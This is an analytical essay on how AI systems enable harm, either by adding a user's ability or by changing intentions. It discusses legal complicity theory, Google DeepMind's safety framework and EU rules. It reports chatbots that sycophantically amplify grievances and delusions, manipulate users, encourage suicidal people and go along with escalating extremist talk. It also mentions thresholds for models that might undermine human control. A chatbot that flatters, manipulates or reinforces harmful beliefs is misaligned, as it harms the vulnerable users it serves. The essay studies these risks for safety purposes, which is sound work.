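# Capability Uplift and Behavioral Influence: Two Channels of AI-Enabled Harm

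## How AI can add ability or change intention

An AI system can contribute to a harmful act by making a person able to carry it out, or by making them want to do it, think it is right, or feel driven to do it. Researchers disagree about whether these are two problems or one.

Suppose Daniel has lost his job at a small logistics company. In one case, he already wants to wipe the company's servers but doesn't know how. A chatbot explains how intruders get into such networks and repairs the code he has copied from a forum. In the other case, Daniel ran those servers for nine years and could wipe them in an afternoon, but he has never thought of doing so. He writes to the chatbot every evening about the dismissal. It agrees with him and then goes a little further than he did, and by the sixth week he believes that his managers conspired against him and deserve to suffer for it.

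Capability uplift is an increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with what they could do with other available tools. The Daniel who lacked know-how received this kind of help. Behavioral influence is a change that an AI system causes in a person's beliefs, feelings, intentions or conduct, as happened to the Daniel who ran the servers. Much behavioral influence is harmless or welcome, as when a chatbot's replies lead someone to see a doctor about a lump.

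*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes uplift with a schematic formula in which a user's effective capability depends on what the user can do unaided, what the AI system can do, and what outside tools and access they have between them. The formula leaves out the harmful objective because the user supplies it. This is misuse in the usual sense, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Behavioral influence covers cases where the AI system changes the user's objective.

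Both definitions depend on a baseline, the comparison condition without the AI system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, let the unassisted group in an uplift study use search engines and documentation, because comparing against people without these tools would inflate the result. If a user could have found the same instructions in ten minutes of searching, the uplift is small, even if the transcript looks alarming. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a model's "marginal risk" relative to existing models as well as other technologies. A new chatbot might help a novice much more than web search does and still add almost no marginal risk, because last year's chatbot gives the same help.

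The baseline is harder to establish for influence. Daniel might have formed the same intention after six weeks of brooding alone or talking to angry friends. Experimenters can at least standardise the alternative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had one group discuss a topic with a model while a control group read static information cards about it. Both the model and the cards favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

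### From users to harms

A short chain of multiplied terms shows where each channel acts:

expected harms = users × P(intention) × P(attempt given intention) × P(success given attempt)

Uplift mainly raises the last term, while influence mainly raises the two before it, the share of users who form the intention and the share of those who act on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has ten million users and 1 in 10,000 of them (1,000 people) intends some particular harm. If 1% of those people try, there are 10 attempts, and if 20% of attempts succeed, there are 2 harms.

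| What changes | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Success rate doubles | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Attempts double | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Both double | 20 | 40% | 8 |

Each channel alone adds 2 harms, but together they add 6. The other 2 come from the interaction between the channels, because the 10 extra attempts also benefit from the 20-percentage-point increase in success. An evaluator who measured each channel separately and added the results would forecast a total of 6 harms, when the actual total is 8. The interaction also makes safeguards more effective, since closing either channel when both are open reduces the total from 8 to 4.

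The leftover harms make it hard to divide credit between the two channels. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem. It models the risk from each of nine kinds of cyberattack as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It divides the increase in risk among these factors using Shapley values, which average what each factor contributes over every order in which the factors could change. In the example above, if the success rate doubles first, it adds 2 harms and the doubled attempts then add 4. If the attempts double first, they add 2 and the success rate then adds 4, so each channel averages 3. (The paper uses the logarithm of the risk, where multiplied factors add, but two equal doublings split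 the credit evenly there too.) Shapley values are a convention for dividing the total fairly, and they don't show which channel caused any particular harm.

No single factor emerged as the main driver of added risk across the nine scenarios. The estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario and from language models simulating experts for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

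Their work also shows why the description of the chain needs the word "mainly". A higher chance of success may attract attackers who would otherwise not have tried, so uplift can raise the number of attempts without persuading anyone. Influence probably also affects the chance of success, since encouragement can keep a person at a difficult task long enough to finish it. The simple chain counts harms but does not measure their severity. Murray and colleagues include a term for damage in dollars, which AI assistance can also increase.

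The terms differ in how much they can increase. A success rate of 20% can rise fivefold at most, but the share of users who hold an intention can grow far more if it starts at 1 in 10,000. Among 10 million users, that share is 1,000 people, and the number would roughly double if conversations led 1 in 10,000 of the other users to adopt the intention. Evidence is needed to determine whether any chatbot has an effect that large, and people who pick up an intention in conversation may act on it less often, or less competently, than people who already had it.

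### Where the influence comes from

Sometimes a person, the operator, uses an AI system to influence others. The operator can instruct a model to sell, recruit or defraud, and the target is whoever talks to the model or reads what it writes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of criminals who use generated messages to get money or sensitive information from people.

Operators can influence people by honest or dishonest means. Rational persuasion uses evidence and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound research on the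 benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They also point out that rational persuasion can cause harm, as when someone follows good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

Influence can also come from the model's own tendencies, without an operator asking for it. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products that developers had optimized for engagement fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs, and they note that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating its users. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examines 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted to an online forum, and classifies about 29% of the excerpts as containing harmful behavior by the chatbot. People post the exchanges that struck them, so the figure is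 a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. In one excerpt, the chatbot requests a virtual necklace from a user who has just run out of coins to buy one. It is debatable whether a request like that reflects a tendency of the model or the company's wish to make sales. A firm that trains a model for sales or engagement is also directing it, but earlier and less visibly than an operator who types an instruction.

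Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate what a model does when directed to manipulate from what it tends to do without that direction. Under "explicit steering", they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. They measured propensity, which is how often a model shows a behavior (here, using manipulative cues), and efficacy, which is how far the model's behavior changes what people believe or do. A model can score high on one and low on the other. Even the non-explicit condition supplies a covert goal, so it doesn't measure how a model behaves without one, such as when a lonely user starts a conversation about nothing in particular.

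The remaining source is a loop, in which the model amplifies what the user brings. Daniel's six weeks were an example. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, sustains these loops. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls the process "bidirectional belief amplification". The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the user returns with a firmer suspicion, and the chatbot's next reply builds on that. In 300 simulated conversations, the user's paranoia increased the chatbot's and vice versa. Because the users were simulated too, this is better evidence about the chatbot than about people.

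In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user. A user's delusional message had more than four times the immediate effect on the chatbot that a chatbot's message had on the user, but that effect faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence was larger. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Users therefore tend to start the delusional talk, which the chatbot then sustains.

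That finding still concerns only the order of events. An unmeasured cause, such as a worsening illness, could influence what both the user and the chatbot say. Many of the logs also came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Mehta and colleagues judge that it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, which would vary a chatbot's replies to people at risk of delusion.

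Loops also make it harder to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs on evidence exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot can still lead this user to spiral into confident error. The risk persisted when the chatbot could state only facts and the user knew about the sycophancy. In that case, spiraling rose clearly above its normal rate once the sycophancy parameter reached 0.2, where 0 is an impartial chatbot. Because the problem lies in the evidence the chatbot supplies and not in any bias or error by the user, a definition of manipulation that covers only damage to the user's reasoning could miss it.

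### The user as perpetrator, victim or both

In both versions of his story, Daniel harms other people. A user can also be the victim. Someone who sends savings to a fraudster's chatbot, or gives up a job to work on a delusional theory of physics, may lose a great deal without hurting anyone else.

When a person uses AI to influence someone else, one event can fall under both definitions. If AI enables a fraudster to write convincing letters in English for the first time, the fraudster has received capability uplift, and the widow who believes the letters has undergone behavioral influence. El-Sayed and colleagues count as AI persuasion both chatbots that persuade people directly and generated text that one person uses word for word on another. They exclude general advice on how to be persuasive, which adds to the asker's ability but does not reach a target by itself.

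In suicide, the user is both perpetrator and victim, and both channels can act on them in the same conversation. Information about means makes an attempt more likely to be fatal, while approval makes an attempt more likely to happen. When the user brings up the harmful behavior, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* calls the chatbot a "facilitator" if it takes part or provides tools and assistance, and an "enabler" if it encourages or endorses the behavior or fails to discourage it. Some of Replika's replies to users who had disclosed a plan to die read as cheerful encouragement. "Facilitation" is the standard word for practical help with a harmful act, and theories of complicity draw a similar distinction between helping and encouraging.

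Failing to discourage someone is harder to classify as influence, because the answer depends on what the AI's reply is compared with. A bland reply to a suicidal message changes nothing compared with no reply, so it would not count as influence against that baseline. It may change a good deal if the person would otherwise have reached a friend by phone.

### Other vocabularies

Capability uplift and behavioral influence are working terms that no single author established as a taxonomy, and published frameworks categorize the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place deliberate manipulation under malicious use, with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but put much of their discussion of dependence on chatbots under systemic risks, in a chapter on human autonomy. Their definition of manipulation also depends on whether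 people are fully aware of what is happening to them. The fitness coach's client, who knows the remarks are meant to sting, might not count as manipulated under that definition but still count as manipulated under the one El-Sayed and colleagues use.

The word "capability" has different meanings in incident research and in developers' safety frameworks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes each incident by the layer at which harm first arose. There, "capability" means that the system's own output was at fault, as with an error or a biased decision. Manipulation, over-reliance and exploitation by a user are all coded as "human interaction", so a fraudster's use of a working system falls in the same category as a user's unhealthy attachment to one. In developers' safety frameworks, "capability" usually refers to what a model can do, and a capability threshold is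 a level of ability at which the framework calls for extra safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds do not measure the risk itself. They are based on what the model could contribute to an attempt to cause harm, and the number of people who will make such an attempt has to be estimated separately.

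## The case for treating ability and influence separately

If analysts must estimate people's chance of success separately from the number who will try, developers and regulators might do well to handle the two separately too. Proponents argue that a chatbot that teaches someone to do harm endangers different people from one that talks someone into it, and that a remedy for one problem does little for the other. Criminal lawyers have long debated a similar distinction because they must decide how much responsibility one person bears for another's crime.

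### Another person's free choice

*Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré (1959), distinguishes inducing another person's wrongful act from merely occasioning harm, for instance by giving someone the opportunity to do it. The distinction rests on a rule about intervening acts, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) examines critically. If a second person freely and deliberately exploits a situation that the first person created, knowing the facts, the harm normally counts as the second person's doing. For example, if a caretaker leaves a side door unlocked and a burglar chooses to use it, the burglary normally counts as the burglar's doing, even though the caretaker provided the opportunity.

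Inducement influences the decision itself. Glanville Williams (1989), in *Finis for Novus Actus?*, quotes Hart and Honoré's view that an instigator can be said to "cause" another person's crime only by using threats, lies or authority. A person under threat isn't choosing freely, and a person who believes a lie isn't choosing based on the facts. Someone who offends after taking a bribe or hearing disinterested advice acts "in consequence of" what the instigator did, which is a looser connection. Williams prefers to say that all these instigators may cause the crime in fact, but that only threats, lies and authority make it imputable to them.

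In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asks why the law holds people liable as accomplices only if they intentionally helped or encouraged the crime, when recklessness is enough for manslaughter. In his example, a bedridden man gives a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers for him. The man realises that the burglar may come back to steal, and the burglar does. The man was reckless, but he is not an accomplice because he did not intend to help with a theft. Kadish concludes that the rule rests mainly on an ethic of self-determination, under which people are not normally responsible for what others decide to do. He thinks this ethic is deeply ingrained but open to question.

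On Kadish's account, both help and encouragement leave the decision with the person who commits the crime, but encouragement bears on whether to act and help bears on how. In *Complicity*, Stewart (2014) describes the resulting view of causation, on which the accomplice no more causes the crime than the perpetrator's genes or family history do, since all of these influence the choice without overriding it.

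Much of the case for separation rests on an asymmetry between help and influence. A person who receives help still decides whether to use it, however much they receive, while influence can grow until very little of the decision is left to them. In the extreme case, someone commits an offence through an innocent proxy. Stewart recounts that European theorists of the early nineteenth century found it perverse to call the person controlling the proxy a mere accomplice. German sentencing rules also treat influence as more serious than help. A helper faces at most three quarters of the penalty for the offence, while an instigator faces the same range as the perpetrator. England and France use one range for everybody, so legal systems can work with or without the distinction.

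People seem to give choice a similar weight in everyday judgments. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's principle that choice affects what people regard as a cause.

The weak point is the idea of a free choice. Britain's House of Lords relied on Hart and Honoré's rule in a case about a man who supplied a drug that another person then injected. *Novus Actus and Beyond* remarks that it is odd to treat an addict craving his next fix as a model of free and informed action. The same doubt arises about a lonely or delusional person talking to an AI.

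The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that one person could cause another's voluntary act, to a degree that depends on how strong a push it took. If a passing remark was enough, the person's own character explains most of the act, but the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied the push if it would have moved almost anyone. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to an English case, Field, in which a man who stood to inherit spent months secretly drugging his victim to make him think he was losing his mind. One evening he pressed whisky on the victim, who died from the alcohol and a sedative. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the victim's decision to drink was uninformed because he didn't know his companion wanted the drink to kill him, but he did know what whisky was. The article argues that the months of manipulation are a better explanation, because they had given him reasons to drink.

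Feinberg's test makes the boundary between ability and influence less clear, since handing a knife to a man in a rage also has a predictable result. But it explains why judging influence requires knowing the history of a relationship, while a single transaction is often enough to judge the supply of a tool.

### The channels point by point

A chatbot's replies can have the effects of help or encouragement even if the chatbot has no guilty mind. The legal distinction between the two can therefore guide the design of safeguards, even where nobody would consider prosecuting the software.

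| Point of comparison | Capability uplift | Behavioral influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Mostly other people | The user or target first, then perhaps others |
| Whose intention matters | The user's | An operator's, a developer's or nobody's |
| Is the content dangerous in itself? | Often | Seldom, line by line |
| Unit of harm | Often one answer or set of instructions | Often a whole relationship |
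| Effect of withholding information | Removes the help, unless it is easy to find elsewhere | Usually small |

In one version of Daniel's case, the dismissed logistics worker lacked know-how, and the chatbot endangered his former employers but not him. They weren't part of the conversation, so the developer had to protect them from its customer. In the other version, Daniel had run the servers, and he was the first person to suffer, weeks before he threatened anyone else. He could have stopped, or a friend could have noticed, and the developer could have protected him by serving him better.

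In the first case, intention is hard to judge, because a trainee in computer security might ask exactly what Daniel asks and need the same answer. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that a guardrail against writing phishing emails will probably also stop a model from writing some ordinary emails. A developer that releases a useful model, knowing that a few customers will abuse it, is in much the same position as Kadish's bedridden man. In the second case, there may be no bad intention to detect. Daniel came to complain about losing his job, and unless an operator had told the chatbot to turn him against the company, nobody intended the outcome.

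Experts can list some dangerous information in advance. A working method for making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever reads it. Network security is less clear, because defenders and intruders use the same knowledge. But a list of forbidden topics would not catch a remark like "You gave them nine years", which is true and which any sympathetic friend might make.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports a test of this problem on Ourdream AI, a companion platform, in September 2025. The researcher invented seven users with different ideologies and had each talk to three companion personalities, repeating every scenario three times. The prompts escalated through five levels: a personal grievance, an ideological explanation, a moral justification, practical questions about violence and a stated intention to commit it. In about 28% of the interactions, the companion was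 still going along with the user at the fifth level. One user asked whether the West was trying to wipe out his values. The companion answered that the West would sooner sell a culture than erase it, and that faith "hardens" under such treatment. This reply feeds the grievance but contains no words that a filter would be likely to catch.

The article argues that reinforcement of this kind accumulates over a conversation, while filters intervene late because they react to explicit wording. Its figures need careful reading because the companion scored a point for reinforcement whenever it acknowledged an escalating statement without challenging it, which is a low bar. Results also varied widely by ideology. "Accelerationist" users, who want to hasten society's collapse, got the most support, while the companion pushed back against far-right users and incels (men who blame women for their lack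 of sexual partners). The test measured propensity on one platform, and because the users were scripts, it could not show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

Harmful help can also build up gradually. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, urges developers to judge the direction of a whole conversation, because refusing one step of a weapons project achieves little if the model assists with the next. So the difference between a single answer and a relationship is one of degree, but the reason for looking at the whole conversation differs. In a weapons project, the evaluator looks for pieces that fit together into a method, which doesn't apply to Daniel's six weeks because there is no method to assemble.

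The two cases differ most when the chatbot withholds something. If it won't explain how intruders get into a network, the Daniel who lacks know-how can't proceed until he finds another source. The other Daniel already knows everything he needs, so the chatbot can withhold only its agreement, and how it does so matters. The Ourdream companion showed contempt in 12% of the cases in which it de-escalated, treating the user's beliefs as weakness. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* warns that such treatment may confirm the user's sense of persecution. A contemptuous refusal to give instructions may also insult the user, but it still withholds the instructions.

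### Extremists, grievances and incidents

Klempner, who works on trust and safety at the AI safety company Alice, is mainly concerned with ability. He argues that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation, because wanting to hurt many people takes no expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, often failed despite having money and plenty of motivation. Written instructions leave out much of the practical knowledge that makes a procedure work. Klempner fears that a model can supply some of that knowledge by diagnosing what went wrong, which a manual cannot do, and that this narrows the gap between what extremists intend and what they can achieve. His argument depends only on there being people who already mean harm, so it would hold even if no chatbot had ever changed anyone's mind.

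Some researchers of political violence consider this focus on misuse incomplete. They argue that by displacing workers, extending state surveillance and weakening communities, AI can create the conditions in which people turn violent, whether or not those people ever use it. Automated decisions add another grievance, because an algorithm can deny someone a benefit without any official clearly having made the decision. People may then direct their anger at whoever is visible. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and investigators recovered writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

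This argument is theoretical. It rests on historical parallels such as the Luddites, who broke machinery in the 1810s, and includes no estimate of how much violence to expect. If it is right, though, it describes a form of influence that safeguards inside a chatbot cannot prevent, since there may be no conversation to moderate. Klempner's remedies, such as better refusals and some verification of users' identities before they get advanced capabilities, would not address it.

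Hoffmann derived another classification from past incidents. She studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, identified six mechanisms of harm, and checked them against a random sample of 200. Three involve an intention to harm: harm by design, where the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose; misuse, where the user turns an ordinary system to harm; and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, such as errors and bias; failures of human oversight; and integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used.

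Hoffmann doesn't use the terms uplift and influence, but where most cases would go is fairly clear. Uplift belongs mainly under misuse. Apps that let anyone make fake sexual images of real people are harm by design, and an attack that disables a model's safeguards is often a step towards misuse. All of these are intentional.

Influence appears on both sides. A phishing campaign is misuse, while a chatbot that threatens its users is an AI failure. Staff deferring to faulty software is a failure of oversight. In Hoffmann's example, a voice-recognition system flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for immigrants to Britain as suspicious, and human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. Amazon's search engine, which ranked products carrying vaccine misinformation above accurate ones, is an example of integration harm. A companion chatbot that validates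 everything its user says, as its makers intended, would probably also count as integration harm.

Hoffmann concludes that different mechanisms call for different remedies, which supports treating ability and influence separately. Her categories also suggest that two channels may be too few, since a fix for phishing would not help staff who trust a machine too readily. She leaves out the effects of AI companions on human relationships because such harm rarely occurs as a single incident. Comparing the channels by counting incidents therefore tends to undercount harm from slow influence.

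### Confidence and information

Critics can reply that giving someone an ability also influences them, since a better chance of success can draw in people who would otherwise not have tried and keep others from giving up. Klempner's rule of thumb is that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles. By this rule, if 1,000 people begin and the effort doubles three times, 125 are left. If AI assistance spares them one doubling, 250 are left.

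Someone who wants to keep the channels apart can accept all of this and still classify the extra 125 people under uplift. They persist because of the help, so a safeguard that removes the help should also stop most of them. But if the chatbot tells the Daniel who ran the servers that he is easily good enough to wipe them, that encouragement adds nothing to his skill, and blocking technical instructions would not prevent it.

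Accepting the reply would require evaluators to record who quits as well as who finishes, because a study that measures only how often assisted people succeed will miss those whom the assistance kept from giving up. The reply also doesn't cover people who form a plan because assistance makes the task look easy, and who may keep pursuing it after the assistance ends.

The other objection is that giving someone information can also influence them. Suppose the chatbot tells Daniel, accurately, that the directors took large bonuses in the month they dismissed him. This answers his question and also makes him angrier. Experiments on persuasion suggest that much of a message's persuasive effect comes from its factual content. If so, informing and influencing will often be the same act. It is also hard to tell afterwards how much one fact contributed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's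 *Causation in the law*, Honoré observes that many reasons bear on a decision, and that it may be impossible to know whether a person would have decided otherwise without one of them.

Hart and Honoré's contrast between lies and disinterested advice partly answers this. Someone who acts on accurate information has made an informed choice, so the act remains theirs in a way it wouldn't if the chatbot had invented the bonuses. But this holds only if the information was also fairly selected. As the model of the ideal reasoner and the sycophantic chatbot showed, true statements can badly mislead a person when something other than the truth determines which ones they hear.

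A more practical answer is to sort facts by whether they give someone a reason to act or a means of acting. For Daniel, the bonuses are a reason and the password to the backup server is a means. A developer could stop the chatbot from revealing the password but let it discuss the bonuses, or could train it to put the bonuses in context without changing its rules on passwords. Some facts, though, provide both a reason and a means. If Daniel learns that nobody at the company reads the access logs, he knows how to avoid being caught and has one less reason to hold back. A developer with separate policies for ability and influence would have to decide which one applies.

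## The case for treating influence as one more dangerous capability

A developer could avoid that decision by putting ability and influence under one policy. The argument for doing so is that a model able to change minds gives a new power to its operator, the person who directs it at others. Influence on the target is therefore also uplift for the operator, and the developer can set a threshold for it, as it would for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

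Suppose a recruiter for a violent group talks to 50 people a month, and one of them joins. With a chatbot, he can hold 5,000 conversations a month. Even if the chatbot is only half as persuasive as he is and wins over 1 person in 100, he gains 50 recruits a month instead of 1. The chatbot's behavioral influence on the recruits is therefore also capability uplift for the recruiter.

The chatbot is the less persuasive of the two, so the whole gain comes from the number of conversations. An evaluator who compared them over a single conversation would miss the danger. A useful threshold has to account for both how many people an operator can reach and how often a conversation persuades someone.

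### How Google DeepMind words its thresholds

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has taken this approach. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out the company's rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. The main thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for models with manipulative abilities that someone could misuse, and it remains in version 3.1 of the framework (2026). Three areas of misuse have critical capability levels: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

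| Area | What puts a model at the threshold | The company's reasons for its security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | It "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" | Defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable of stealing the model |
| Cyber | It "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | States might want to steal the model, but automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage |
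| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | It "possesses manipulative capabilities sufficient" to change "beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" | The harm is slower, and society has workable defenses against large-scale misuse |

In all three areas, the result must also be additional expected harm at a severe scale.

A model "provides" uplift to somebody, so an evaluator has to compare what that person achieves with and without the model. A model can "possess" an ability even if nobody uses it. The manipulation threshold refers to a model and the people whose beliefs change, but not to an operator, although the operator's new power is the reason for treating influence as misuse.

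The difference would matter in the recruiter's case, because an uplift study would compare his 50 recruits with the one he could have recruited alone. An evaluator who wanted to know what capability the model itself has would more naturally have it talk to volunteers and measure how much their views changed, as Akbulut and colleagues did in the experiments the company bases its testing on. By that measure, the chatbot looks half as dangerous as the recruiter.

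The verb "possess" doesn't prove much, though, because Google DeepMind defines all its critical capability levels as the minimal capabilities a model must "possess" to cause severe harm. The requirement of additional harm also reintroduces a comparison. The company doesn't provide a method for estimating severe harm in the world from a shift in volunteers' views.

A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. An evaluator should therefore compare a persuasive chatbot with leaflets, call centers and paid human persuaders, not with an earlier chatbot. This baseline is stricter than the "marginal risk" standard in the *International AI Safety Report*.

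Google DeepMind considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether it can release a model that has reached a threshold. It may reason that its own release adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Several developers could reason this way at once, and each might be right about its own release while the total risk kept growing.

For all three thresholds, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", a standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and tampering. A thief with the weights could remove the model's safeguards. The standard builds on a level devised by the research organization RAND and adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock threat hunting to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version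 3.0, had the same wording for the manipulation threshold but recommended Security Level 2.

The reasons for not setting a higher level for manipulation make sense for public campaigns. If an operator floods an election with false stories, journalists and rival parties have some time to expose them. But slow harm can also be harder to notice, especially in private. A companion chatbot could talk to a user for six months without anyone else seeing what it says. Protecting the model's weights from theft wouldn't help that user, because the harm comes from the official product.

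### Harm without an operator

Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm caused by "threat actors" who use the critical capabilities of released or stolen models. The recruiter fits this definition. The chatbot that talked to the Daniel who ran the servers fits less easily, because nobody had directed it to turn him against his managers. If Daniel then wipes the servers, he uses only his own skills, so his act is malicious but isn't misuse of the chatbot.

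The company's risk assessment reflects its focus on threat actors. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company estimates the risk remaining after safeguards. It suggests considering how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related incidents have happened. Its corresponding list for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, also includes the model's own propensity.

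Leaving propensity off the misuse list makes sense for CBRN weapons, because the risk depends on what a determined attacker can get out of the model and hardly at all on how often it provides a recipe for nerve gas unprompted. For influence, propensity may account for most of the risk. Suppose two models are equally persuasive when an operator directs them, but when undirected, one uses manipulative tactics in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the other in 1 in 100. Over a million ordinary conversations, the first would produce 100 manipulative conversations and the second 10,000. An evaluator who used only the factors on the misuse list could rate the two models the same.

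Parts of the framework support a more generous reading. The factors are only examples, and Google DeepMind says it also considers its models' propensities at an earlier stage, when it looks for risks of every kind. Some of its suggested safeguards against misuse, such as safety training and monitoring, would probably reduce unprompted manipulation too. And because the manipulation threshold doesn't mention an operator, a model could reach it without one. An evaluator at the company could cite the text to justify investigating unprompted manipulation, but could also skip that investigation and still follow everything in the misuse section.

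The misalignment section is unlikely to fill the gap. Its lower threshold covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might seriously undermine human control. A chatbot can flatter a sick man into giving up his medication without either. The section's higher thresholds cover models that speed up or automate AI research.

The scale of harm is a further obstacle. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. So far they exist only for CBRN weapons and for stealth and situational awareness, not for manipulation or cyber. A model could therefore do significant harm through influence without reaching any threshold. The company would then deem the model's risk acceptable under the framework, though it says it may add more tracked levels.

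*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the AI governance organization GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the company for not explaining how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm. Influence raises the same problem. If a chatbot worsens the delusions of one user in 100,000, each case is serious for the person affected, but whether the total counts as "severe" depends on how the company adds up the cases.

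On the most natural reading, the framework doesn't cover a chatbot that harms its user with no operator directing it. A business that tunes a companion chatbot to keep people talking is a harder case, because the business has directed the model. But it would be odd to call a company's product team a threat actor.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union also treats manipulation as a dangerous capability in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to CSET, the code requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation.

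The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines harmful manipulation as a risk from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition includes significantly enhancing capabilities for such influence, particularly in multi-turn exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect it.

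"Strategic" and "targeting" both suggest somebody with a plan, so this definition also fits the recruiter better than Daniel's chatbot. One lonely user is not a large population, and is usually not a high-stakes decision-maker. Elsewhere, however, the drafters go further than Google DeepMind does in its misuse section. They list both the capability and the tendency to manipulate among the sources of risk that developers should consider. Their examples, which developers must draw on when looking for risks beyond the four, include public mental health and radicalising content.

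However, the code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and flattery is not. A developer could argue that an older, weaker chatbot can draw a vulnerable person into a delusion just as well, so the risk falls outside the code. The safety chapter also applies only to developers of advanced models, not to a firm that builds a companion app on somebody else's model.

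The definition has critics even when applied to the campaigns it seems meant to cover. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the mention of democratic processes but calls the language abstract and asks for it to name concrete threats such as vote suppression. A developer can test whether its model will write messages that tell people the wrong polling day, but it is much less clear what test would measure "strategic distortion".

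The code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are binding. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address under the rules that became enforceable on August 2. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

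### Article 5 and the test of significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices outright for AI systems of any size, including general-purpose chatbots and companion apps. Its ban on manipulation applies only if a case meets all four conditions set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. And the distorted behavior must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

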